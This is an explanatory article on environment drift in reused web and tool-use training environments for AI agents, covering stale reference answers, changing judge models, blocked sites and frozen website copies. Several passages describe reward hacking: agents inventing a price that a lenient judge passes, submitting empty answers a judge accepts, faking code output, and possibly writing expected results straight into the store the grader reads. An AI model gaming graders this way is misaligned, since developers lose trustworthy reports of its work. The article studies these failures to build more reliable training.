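# Environment drift in web and tool-use training tasks for AI agents

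## What can change under a reused training environment

An AI agent is a language model that acts on software by clicking and typing in a web browser, calling online services, or running commands on a computer. Developers train agents largely by trial and error. They give the model a task on a website or in a program, score the result with an automatic check, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The websites, programs and checks are expensive to prepare, so developers like to reuse them for later models. Meanwhile, the software keeps changing. A shop might redesign its pages, an online service might change what a request does, or a code library might release a new version.

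Environment drift is any change to a training environment, or to the check that scores it, that happens after the task is written and isn't made for the task's sake. The field has no settled name for it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "task drift" for changes to the packages, web content or public APIs (interfaces through which programs call each other) that a test relies on, when those changes come after its release. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) uses "dependency drift" for software packages that no longer match what a task's build expects. Deliberate repairs don't count as environment drift, though they also change scores. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, lists task fixes, website updates and code changes among the things that can change an agent's result, and its developers compare results only within one official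 release.

### One task, from instruction to reward

Amazon Science's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* includes a sample task of buying the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M. The agent must search, filter, compare prices over several pages of results and check the fabric before it acts. "Buy a shirt" would be too vague to require these steps. In a variant that spends no money, the agent finds the shirt and reports its price.

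In a web shopping task, the environment is the website, its catalogue and its starting state (such as an empty basket and no filters set), together with the actions the agent can take. An environment can also be a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a set of APIs with no web page. The task is the instruction plus a grader, which is the code or model that checks whether an attempt succeeded. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, use the terms in roughly this way but warn that the boundary is fuzzy. In coding work, an environment often has a single task, while a replica of an office program may have hundreds.

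The agent receives the instruction and a view of the page, either a screenshot or a text listing of the page's elements. It replies with one action, the browser carries it out and returns a new view, and this repeats until the agent declares that it has finished. For the shirt, the agent might type "blue cotton shirt", tick size M, sort by price, open the first result, find that the fabric is a blend, go back, open the second and answer "$18.50". That complete attempt is a rollout. The grader then compares $18.50 with a reference answer, the price that the task's writer stored, and returns a reward, for instance 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For the buying version, the grader would look for the order in the shop's database. When an exact comparison won't work, developers use a judge model, a language model that reads the answer or the screenshots and grades the attempt.

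A reward of 0 doesn't show which click went wrong, so in reinforcement learning the training program has the model attempt the same task several times, with some randomness in its choices, and compares the attempts. If three of eight attempts end at $18.50, the program changes the model's numerical weights to make the actions in those three more probable and the actions in the other five less so. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards don't differ, and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. Each round changes the weights only slightly, and the updated model makes slightly different mistakes, so the program uses the same task again.

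How often a task is repeated depends on the training run. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project that builds synthetic applications for training, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues refer to thousands of repetitions of one task. Their published run used 16 tasks per step with eight rollouts each for 50 steps, a total of 6,400 rollouts over 353 distinct tasks, or about 18 per task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes 64 rollouts per task in each run and five runs in a task's lifetime, or 320 rollouts in total. Repeating a task thousands of times would take longer runs or more reuse than either set of figures implies.

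### Why developers reuse environments

The most obvious reason to reuse an environment is its cost. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the price of a website replica at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. These were one-time purchases that can also be used for future models. Replicas of complex products cost more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for something like Slack. Tasks cost extra, mostly $200 to $2,000 each. Three hundred tasks at $1,000 each would cost fifteen times as much as a $20,000 site, so when a site changes, the tasks that no longer fit it may be the larger loss.

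Computing time adds to the cost. Erdil and colleagues estimated in August 2025 that one task would soon use about $480 of computing time per run. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments and had an interest in showing that cheap tasks end up wasting money, but the general argument also applies to drift, because a task spoilt by drift wastes the rollouts spent on it.

Another reason to keep old tasks is that some are still too hard for the current model. Barber and Denain's interviewees described mixing in tasks that the model never solves at first, because some become learnable later in training, and dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. If developers continue this practice from one model to the next, the hardest tasks come into use last, when their environments have had the most time to drift. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers also reuse rollouts, the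 records of earlier runs, in later stages of training, and a mistaken score can be carried over with them.

### What moves

The page itself is the most obvious thing that can change. A redesign may move the size filter from a side column into a pop-up menu, or add a step between the search and the results. A recorded sequence of clicks that used to be correct then becomes what Amazon Science calls a misleading example. *TimeWarp* (2026) provides versions of the same websites in the styles of different eras of the internet, so researchers can study this kind of change by setting the same goal on each version. Layout can also depend on the visitor's location. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence WebVoyager* that the sports site ESPN shows ice hockey on its home page only in some locations. Moving the training machines to another country may therefore change the environment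 even if the site's owner changes nothing.

Listings and prices change more often than page layout. The correct answer to a task such as finding the cheapest shirt changes when that shirt sells out or a cheaper one is listed. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), whose *WebGym* collects nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites, point out that a shop's home page may show different products on every visit, so the same clicks lead to different outcomes. Slower changes also affect tasks. *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes a small web agent and a test set for it, mentions restaurants that close, discontinued products and businesses that stop hiring. Its developers designed the test tasks to stay valid at least until the end of November 2025 and expected to refresh them afterwards.

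Tasks that depend on the date or time can change even when the website does not. Akkil and colleagues audited WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on live websites, and found more than 75 with fixed dates, including a search for a hotel in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024. Researchers commonly shift such dates into the future, but this can change the difficulty, since a date eight months ahead can take more clicks to reach in a calendar than one three weeks ahead. A task about locksmiths that are "open now" also depends on the hour and the time zone.

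Access rules change too. A shop can put its prices behind a login or start turning automated browsers away. Barber and Denain report that Amazon now blocks most AI agents. Such restrictions can reduce the number of tasks a model completes. Pandya and colleagues tested one trained model on WebVoyager with and without a browser service that removes the usual blocks on data-centre traffic. The model completed 71.5% of the tasks with the service and 55.6% without.

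An API's fields or behaviour can change. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared two releases of the GitHub MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's functions to AI agents as tools. When a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.3.0 asks GitHub for a public repository and version 1.4.0 asks for a private one. The tool's published description changed along with this default, but Kim and Kang also found servers whose behaviour changed while the relevant descriptions stayed identical. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) draws on successive versions of 515 tool servers and classifies the changes by whether developers added, removed or replaced tools or parameters, or only reworded the descriptions. Rewording counts as a change because an agent relies on the description to decide how to call a tool.

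The software packages beneath the websites and APIs can also change. The Laguna report names nine tasks in which its developers repaired dependency drift. Another task, built on the programming library Tokio, failed because of mismatched packages, so the developers pinned three of them, which means they specified the exact version of each that the environment installs.

The judge model is the least obvious part of the environment that can change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of the same models score a fixed pool of research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, and 59% of the top 30% selection changed from version 3.1. The newer version still wrote a distinct justification for each proposal. Both versions could tell good from bad when scoring code reviews, so a developer cannot infer the effect of a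 version change from the model's name. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five version changes studied in essay scoring shifted the severity of the marks, in no consistent direction. Neither study graded agents at work, but when a judge model sets an agent's reward, that reward also depends on a scoring standard that can change with the model's version.

An environment can still drift when its developers own all of it. Pandya and colleagues control the database behind EchoChat, a team-messaging application in their collection, but EchoChat's grader became misaligned with the data until it could grade only 34% of the tasks. Realigning the grader and the data raised the share to 99%.

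### Visible breaks and silent changes

Some drift causes a visible break, where the task won't run or the grader can't score it, and an error appears that someone can notice. After a silent change, the task still runs and returns a score, but the score no longer measures the same thing. Suppose a task asks for the price of the cheapest shirt and the stored answer is $18.50, but that shirt has sold out and the cheapest one left costs $21. An agent that does everything right and reports $21 earns 0, while one that skips the search and repeats a remembered $18.50 earns 1.

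Most kinds of change can take either form. The examples below are invented, all for the shirt task.

| What moves | Visible break | Silent change |
|---|---|---|
| Page layout and workflow | The search page no longer loads in the agent's browser | Sorting by price now clears the size filter, and the task becomes harder |
| Listings and prices | The product page that the grader opens has gone | A cheaper shirt arrives, and the right answer scores 0 |
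| Calendar date | The shop's site rejects a fixed delivery date in the past | A sale ends at midnight, between two rollouts |
| Login and bot-blocking | Every rollout stops at a login page | Automated visitors see a shorter catalogue |
| API fields and behaviour | The price field disappears and the grader crashes | The price field now excludes tax |
| Software packages | The browser program fails to start | A new library reads "18,50" as 1850 |
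| Judge model | The provider withdraws the version | The new version accepts "about $18" |

One small sample suggests that neither unreachable sites nor mismatched reference answers are rare. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) tested a web agent on 100 public tasks on live sites. Sixteen sites were unreachable, and in 13 tasks the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity. These counts are rough, because a site that one network cannot reach may work from another, and a mismatched definition may have been there from the start. Still, checking only for connection errors would have missed the 13 tasks with mismatched answers.

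Even a broken build can go unnoticed, because the pass rate may still look normal. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that had been extensively reviewed before release, and found defects in 28, including 12 with drift. In one of the 12, overfull-hbox, a faulty build left the grader without a correct result to compare against, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. Agents passed the task 53.3% of the time before the repair and 36.7% after it.

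Error records help detect visible failures in the environment. *OpenWebRL* (2026), a system for training on live websites, records why each rollout ended, so that a network fault or browser crash is not mistaken for a failure by the model. These records do not catch rollouts that end normally but are scored against a wrong reference answer.

### Why training suffers more than evaluation

Pandya and colleagues argue that an occasional evaluation can tolerate drift but training cannot, because training repeats the same task so many times and needs the environment to stay the same each time. The Terminal-Bench repairs show how much drift an evaluation can tolerate. Individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 percentage points after the 28 tasks were repaired, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The unrepaired tasks had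 therefore mostly ranked the agents correctly, though two agents with close scores could swap places.

Training uses each reward to update the model's weights, usually without a person checking it first, so a grader that rewards wrong answers can teach the model to give them. Amazon Science warns that the algorithm will optimise for a noisy grader's errors. Comparing rollouts also assumes that they all faced the same shop. If the price changes after the fourth attempt, part of the difference in reward reflects when each attempt ran, and this distortion can be calculated.

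A large training run lasts days or weeks, so a site can change partway through. The run's traffic can also cause a change, because website owners slow down or block automated visitors at request rates well below what reinforcement learning needs. If a reference answer is wrong, a developer can correct it and repeat an evaluation, but a model already trained on the resulting rewards keeps what it learned from them.

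Pandya and colleagues, who build synthetic environments themselves, argue for this but did not test it by training one model on a drifting site and another on a fixed copy. However, Bai and colleagues trained an agent on live websites, and its success rate on unseen sites rose from 26.2% to 42.9%.

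## How drift distorts the reward a model learns from

The agent that Bai and colleagues trained on live websites improved even though some of its rewards were probably wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how a model can learn from a faulty grader and when it starts learning the wrong thing.

### The reward gap

A grader can fail a correct rollout or pass a wrong one. Let a be the share of correct rollouts that it fails, and b the share of wrong rollouts that it passes. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, correct rollouts earn 1 − a on average and wrong ones earn b. The expected gap between them is therefore

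1 − a − b.

With a perfect grader, the gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong rollouts is 1. If a website changes and the grader begins to fail 20% of correct rollouts (a = 0.2) and pass 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1), the gap shrinks to 0.7, and correct rollouts still receive more reward on average. When a + b equals 1, the reward carries no information about correctness. When the sum exceeds 1, wrong rollouts receive more reward on average than correct ones, and training pushes the model towards them.

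Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same relation in the form (1 − a − b) × true reward + b. Because b is the same for every rollout, it cancels out when the training program compares rollouts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze how reward errors affect group-relative training, which scores each rollout against the average for its task. They predict that accuracy rises if the gap is positive, stays the same if it is zero and falls if it is negative. As long as the gap is positive, errors slow learning but do not lower final accuracy. They tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell with the sign of the gap.

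Real training runs end before the model reaches its final level, and at that stage the type of error matters too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the scores from these Python experiments at a gap of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false fails, and 14.6 when most were false passes.

The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every task, but errors from drift are concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose 50 tasks in a pool of 1,000 have outdated reference answers. The average gap across the pool is still about 0.95. But in those 50 tasks the grader marks every correct rollout as wrong, so a is 1 and the gap is −b, which is zero at best. Group-relative training compares rollouts only within a task, so the other 950 tasks don't correct the comparison in these 50.

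### One stale price and eight rollouts

Suppose a model has to find the price of a shirt. The shirt cost $24 when the task's writer stored the reference answer, but it now costs $29. In five of eight rollouts, the model finds the shirt and reports $29. In one, it skips the search and reports $24 from memory, and in the other two it ends without an answer. The model could have learned the $24 price in an earlier training run on the same task, when that answer was still right.

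The training program gives each rollout an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes a rollout's actions more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Only the $24 rollout passes, so the average reward is 0.125.

| Rollouts | Reported price | Advantage with the stale answer ($24) | Advantage with the correct answer ($29) |
|---|---|---|---|
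| 5 | $29 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| 1 | $24, from memory | +0.875 | −0.625 |
| 2 | none | −0.125 | −0.625 |

In the formula, a is 1 and b is 1/3, so the gap is −1/3. The five correct rollouts get the same advantage as the two that found nothing.

GRPO, a widely used form of group-relative training, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33 here. The advantages become about +2.65 for the stale answer and −0.38 for each other rollout. This division magnifies rare passes. A single pass in a group of G rollouts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), or about 7.9 in a group of 64.

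Drift also affects what the model learns from the steps before the final answer. *OpenWebRL* applies a rollout's advantage to everything the model wrote in it, across all turns. With the stale price, the searching and filtering that led to $29 would become slightly less probable, and skipping the search would become more probable. Amazon Science warns that penalising every step of a failed rollout can suppress useful skills, such as navigation that went well until a later mistake. The five $29 rollouts would be penalised this way even though they contained no mistakes.

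Repeated training on the task makes this worse. Once three of eight rollouts end with $24, the wrong answer that the grader accepts, each of the three gets +0.625 after subtracting the group's average reward, and the other five get −0.375. If all eight end with $24, the rewards are equal and the model stops learning from the task, which now has a 100% pass rate even though every rollout is wrong.

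The price can also change partway through a group. Suppose all eight rollouts correctly report the price they see, but it rises from $24 to $29 after the fourth. The first four get +0.5 and the last four get −0.5, although the agent worked equally well in all of them. The updates to steps that both halves share roughly cancel out, but training still makes "$24" more probable and "$29" less probable.

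### Broken tasks and the filters that hide them

A task that breaks completely does less harm than one that breaks in only some rollouts. If all eight rollouts stop at a login page, they all earn 0, so every advantage is 0. The developer loses the computing time and the use of the task, but the model learns nothing false. If three rollouts time out and the other five succeed, the three get an advantage of −0.625 for something the model could not control. Some training systems therefore mark such rollouts invalid instead of failed.

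Groups with equal rewards provide no learning signal, so many training systems filter them out. *OpenWebRL* does this, which removes tasks that are too easy along with groups dominated by environment failures. The sampler that Amazon Science describes tracks each task's recent success rate and more often picks tasks in a middle band, for example 30% to 70%.

These filters save computing time, but they also hide breaks that would otherwise be visible. When a site starts blocking the agent, the success rate on its tasks drops to zero, the same as for tasks that are too hard. The sampler drops both kinds, and unless the developer separately records why rollouts end, the pool of usable tasks shrinks without anyone noticing.

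Silent changes can pass through the same filters. The shirt task has a success rate of 12.5%, so its rewards differ between attempts and the group stays in training. As the model learns to answer $24, the success rate rises into the middle band, and a sampler like Amazon's would choose the task more often.

The filter even selects for the harmful cases. When a reference answer is stale, every correct rollout earns 0. If no rollout produces the old answer, all the rewards are 0 and the filter drops the task as too hard. The stale tasks that remain are therefore the ones where a wrong answer was rewarded.

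Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested whether this kind of filter protects a model from wrong reference answers. They replaced half the reference answers in a set of maths problems with wrong ones, then trained on the set with plain GRPO and five more elaborate algorithms, two of which discard groups with equal rewards. None of the five improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all of them ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct answers.

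### When a blocked site meets a lenient judge

A blocked site usually causes a visible break, because no rollout can complete the task, but a judge model that is too lenient can turn the block into a silent change. Suppose the shop shows all eight rollouts a human-verification page. Seven report that they could not reach the catalogue, and the judge fails them. The eighth invents a price of $26 and describes a plausible search, and the judge passes it. The invented price gets +0.875 and each honest report gets −0.125, as in the stale-price example. A strict judge would have failed all eight, with no effect on the model.

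Judge models sometimes pass answers that contradict the evidence they have. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents in a simulated web. In one of its tasks, the correct total was 21,042, but the judge passed two rollouts that submitted 10,102 and 8,862. In another, the judge passed all six rollouts although none had the right total, and the wrong figures were visible in its input. The researchers selected these cases, so the examples don't show how often such errors happen.

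A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how many of its errors are false passes, which matters most here. The judge in *Weblica* (2026), another system for training web agents, agreed with human graders 88% of the time. Invented answers are much more likely to earn a reward if most of the remaining 12% are false passes than if most are false fails. *Weblica* also used the judge to select 51,700 successful rollouts for the model to imitate. A false fail at that stage only removes an example, while a false pass gives the model a bad example to copy.

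*OpenWebRL* reports that a weak judge harmed training on live websites. With a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the judge, the agent earned higher training rewards but completed substantially fewer tasks in evaluation. A judge of about the same size, trained on 12,500 rollouts labelled by the stronger model GPT-4.1, did not cause this problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case from maths, where training against a judge model collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. Neither experiment isolated the effect of blocked sites, so the invented shirt price is only a prediction from the arithmetic.

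### How often a failure verdict is wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, estimated how often graders wrongly report failure. They took 150 published rollouts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and checked each against its screenshots and recorded actions. Two judge models reviewed all 150, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed.

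They found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of cases (6.7% to 16.6%), the agent had done the task and the grader rejected its work. In another 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%), the task was broken, so the failure was not the agent's. The labels involve some judgement. On the 104 rollouts that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts labelled wrong ranged from 7.7% for one judge model to 20.2% for one human group.

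Only part of the 15.3% comes from drift. Most of the 16 wrongful rejections happened because the grader was too narrow. One WebArena grader failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. Drift is clearest in AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web. There, 5 of 23 failures (21.7%) came from tasks broken by problems such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls. In one of these tasks, a search for a place to eat, the agent got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 10% to 42%. The only other broken tasks were two in OSWorld, which runs on virtual machines. In one, the agent had to report the battery level of a machine that had no battery data.

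The audit does not give a value for a or b. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not estimate b, the share of wrong rollouts that pass. Their 10.7% is the share of failure verdicts that are wrong, whereas a is the share of correct rollouts that are marked as failures, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, all its passes are correct, and 10.7% of its failures are really successes. If 40 attempts pass, about 6 of the 60 failures are correct, and a is about 14%. If only 10 pass, nearly 10 of the 90 failures are correct, and a is about 49%. The same rate of wrong failure verdicts therefore mislabels a much larger share of correct rollouts on hard tasks, where a model has few successes to learn from.

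### How much grader error training can tolerate

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 deliberately corrupted rewards to test how much corruption a model could withstand. Most used maths or coding problems, where researchers can measure true accuracy.

Models tolerate random reward errors fairly well, though how well depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that swapped pass and fail rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of rewards were swapped.

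In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within about 1 point of training without reversals. It stayed within about 2 points at 30% but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, as the interval for the change in score at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

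Reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its correct value, or 60% of it when p is 20%. Training still moves in the correct direction over time because Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up. A stale reference answer causes the same error every time until someone replaces it. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots of this kind.

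Zhu and Kang's experiments come closer to drift because their wrong answers stayed wrong. They replaced the reference answers to maths problems with mistakes the model itself had made before training. Accuracy fell at every error rate they tested, by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The share of mismatched reference answers in Han's small sample of live web tasks was also close to 10%, but wrong answers may affect training on web tasks differently.

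The damage was not visible in the training reward. When every reference answer was wrong, the model's average reward was 149% higher than in clean training, because the model was already inclined to give those wrong answers. The same could happen if a model remembered a price from an earlier training run.

Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes in a real dataset used to train models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Like stale answers, these errors stayed the same throughout training, but drift did not cause them, and they were far more common than stale answers are likely to be.

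Whether a persistent error is a false fail or a false pass can matter more than how often it occurs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic using graders with specific faults. When a grader rejected correct answers in one format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually scored nearly as well as with a correct grader. An API that starts rejecting one date format might have a similarly limited effect if the agent can find another that works. If a grader failed every answer in a domain, the model would have nothing to learn from in that domain.

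False passes did more lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were close to correct, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the model learned to write imitation code and make up the output. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting close answers only if they erred in one direction. This grader made fewer errors at the start than the one that accepted close answers in either direction, yet it produced a worse model. Checking a grader's error rate before training therefore may not show how much harm the grader will do.

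A positive reward gap doesn't guarantee that training will improve a model. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the grader passed 20% of wrong answers and failed either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Correct answers were therefore always at least 35 percentage points more likely to pass than wrong ones, but the model's average score on six maths tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. Adjusting the updates for the grader's error rates raised the average to more than 31%. Zhu and Kang tried one of these adjustments when training with wrong reference answers and found no consistent benefit, even when they supplied the true error rate.

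Some persistent errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak software tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing the model's accuracy on other problems. They conclude that an error's effect depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and repeat it. By this reasoning, a stale price is most harmful when the model has already learned the old price, and otherwise mostly wastes computing time.

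This evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agents. *OpenWebRL*'s comparison of judges is a partial exception, but it did not measure the effect of drift.

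## Building a frozen copy of a website, and what still moves inside it

If the shop in the stale-price example had kept its prices, the stored answer of $24 would have stayed correct. Developers can get close to that stability with a frozen copy, which is a replica or snapshot of a site that they run themselves and reset to the same state before every rollout. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known set, with working copies of several kinds of website and 812 tasks. It avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs and changes to content and settings make fair comparisons over time difficult. Other teams have since reused, repaired and audited WebArena, so much of the evidence on how frozen copies fail also comes from it.

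### Six steps and what each one prevents

To choose which applications to build, Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories. They built one site for each of the four most common: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing an online shop. They added a map and a copy of English Wikipedia. The sites run on open-source software, and the code-hosting site is based on GitLab's code. Because developers install the software themselves, they choose its version, and nobody else can redesign the pages, hide the prices behind a login or block automated visitors.

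The next step is to freeze the site's data so that, for example, the cheapest shirt doesn't sell out. Zhou and colleagues imported samples from real sites and gave the agent's accounts a history. The shop's customer has more than 35 orders over two years, and the GitLab user maintains several popular projects. If a script generates any of the data at random, it needs a fixed seed (the number that determines the random choices), or each rebuild will produce a different catalogue.

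The clock keeps moving in a frozen copy of a website. WebArena's sites come as Docker containers, packages that hold a program with its files and settings and run separately from other programs on the machine. But a container takes the date from the machine it runs on. Restarting a shop from a 2023 container restores its 2023 orders but leaves the date current, so the answer to "How much did I spend last month?" becomes zero. Saved logins can also expire, since WebArena's agents start out logged in through a stored cookie, and cookies often have an expiry date.

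*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) gives an example task that asks for the fastest flight from New York to Los Angeles on June 15, 2026. That date had already passed when the benchmark appeared in November. A real booking site would reject it, so a copy must either accept past dates or run on an earlier clock. The server, the database and the agent's browser all need to use the same date. Setting the clock to the same time before each rollout and letting it run is usually better than stopping it, because pages rely on it for timeouts.

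Isolation keeps rollouts from interfering with each other. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how, when several agents train on one shared shop, an agent can find a product in the cart that another agent put there. Its reward then depends partly on what the other agent did. Developers can give every rollout its own server, or they can keep one server and separate the data inside it. *OSWorld 2.0* uses the second method. Its websites identify each agent by a browser cookie and show it only the state that belongs to that cookie.

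A reset removes whatever the previous rollout left behind. It has to cover everything the agent can change, which may include uploaded files, search indexes and login sessions as well as the database. WebArena has reset scripts, but in its standard set-up all tasks share one container per site. WebArena's instructions suggest resetting only after a run of the whole benchmark, according to *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026). *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) runs WebArena tasks in three rounds and restores the sites between rounds. Kerboua and colleagues reset each of their 20 applications before every task.

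Large containers discourage frequent resets. WebArena Verified, a later revision of the benchmark, includes instructions for building smaller versions, which shrink the shop's container from 117 GB to 17.8 GB according to ServiceNow's *Environments* page. Each container also has a small control server that lets a training program check the site's health and reset it with a web request, as described on ServiceNow's *environment control* page.

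The last step is to block outside traffic. Otherwise, an agent can follow a link out of the copy, and a page can load images, fonts or map tiles from third-party servers. *OSWorld 2.0* hosts the sites with task-relevant information but leaves the rest of the web open for searching, so search results can still change from one rollout to the next.

### Three ways to build the copy

WebArena gives agents real software with all its complications, but this approach only works where the code is open. Amazon's code is private, so WebArena uses a generic shop named OneStopShop. For *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025) instead wrote simulations of 11 well-known sites, including Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. They fixed the prices, availability and messages, locked the dates and time zones, and removed logins and CAPTCHAs.

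REAL keeps each site's changeable state in localStorage, a small store inside the browser. This makes rollouts easy to isolate, because separate browser profiles have separate stores. Visiting `/clear` on a site resets its state, and `/finish` shows what has changed since the start. For tasks that require an action, the grader compares the store before and after the rollout and passes the rollout only if every required change matches exactly. A judge model grades written answers. Developers can also use `/config` to introduce faults, such as a slow network or a failed ride booking, and get the same fault in every rollout.

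The design has two weaknesses for training. REAL's developers host the sites publicly, which saves work, but a team that trains on the hosted version depends on a server that others can change. REAL also lets agents control the browser through a developer interface that can run any code in the page, so an agent using it could in principle write the expected result directly into the browser store that the grader reads. Restricting agents to clicks and typing would prevent this.

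In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) used a coding agent to clone websites. Their system, VeriEnv, gives the coding agent screenshots of a real site, and the agent writes the pages, the server code, a database and a set of reset scripts. It then opens the clone in a browser, looks for functions that don't work and repairs them. It also writes a Python library that graders can use to query the clone's database. The agent being trained never has access to this library.

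A language model then writes about 50 tasks for each site, each with a short program that checks whether the task is possible and computes the answer. In one task on a clone of apartments.com, the agent must find the name and lowest monthly price of the first listing in Columbus, Ohio, after sorting by price. The program runs the same search through the Python library and gets "Reed-Hill Apartments", and the grader checks that the agent's answer includes that name. Because the answer comes from the clone's database, it matches the clone when the task is written, even if the real site has since changed.

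| | WebArena | REAL | VeriEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | Open-source applications in containers | Hand-written simulations of 11 known sites | Clones of 149 sites by a coding agent |
| Tasks | 812 | 112 | 7,400 |
| Where state lives | Each site's server | The agent's browser | Each clone's database |
| Reset | Scripts that restore the containers | A visit to `/clear` | Scripts by the coding agent |
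| Grader | Checks of the answer, address or page, some with a judge model | Comparison of state before and after, or a judge model | A program that queries the database |
| Main weakness | Slow to reset, and state carries over between tasks | Few tasks, and a store that some agents can edit | Faults in the clones and graders |

### What VeriEnv's clones cost and what they taught

A clone took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a commercial replica at about $20,000. This difference in price is weak evidence about quality, and Chae and colleagues found many faults in the clones. The coding agent failed to produce a usable clone for 39 of the 136 sites they analyzed, often because a start-up script was missing or the agent had generated no tasks. Four graduate students then checked a small sample of the finished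 clones and found that about 90% of functions worked and 90% of the tasks were possible, but only 76% of the tasks' graders judged the result correctly.

The most common cause of those grading errors was drift inside the clone. Some reset scripts refilled the database without keeping the random seed, so the listings changed while the stored answer stayed the same. A grader whose stored answer is still Reed-Hill Apartments will then fail an agent that correctly names the new first listing. Chae and colleagues could detect and fix these cases by rerunning the checking programs after the reset.

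A generated site can reset correctly and still have defects that make tasks impossible. In a frozen copy, an impossible task stays impossible in every rollout until somebody removes it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 websites written by language models and found an average of 12.4 defects per site, such as dead links and prices that differed between pages. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible before automatic checks and repairs, compared with 94.8% afterward.

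Chae and colleagues trained two small models on 97 clones. They had the models attempt each task several times, then trained them to imitate only the attempts that passed. They tested the trained models on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, and on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. They did not clone any of the test sites, and they dropped 80 of the live tasks because the sites blocked agents or caused similar problems.

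| Model | WebArena-Lite, before | After | Online-Mind2Web, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.88% | 13.94% | 13.18% | 20.45% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.03% | 12.73% | 11.36% | 24.55% |

Both models improved on sites they had never seen, including live ones, but the advantage over other training data is less clear. When Chae and colleagues trained the LLaMA model on ADP, an existing collection of agent recordings, it solved 53 of the 220 live tasks, compared with 54 after training on the clones. ADP overlaps with Online-Mind2Web's subject matter, which may explain why it did well there. On WebArena-Lite, the model scored 12.73% after training on the clones and 9.09% after training on ADP.

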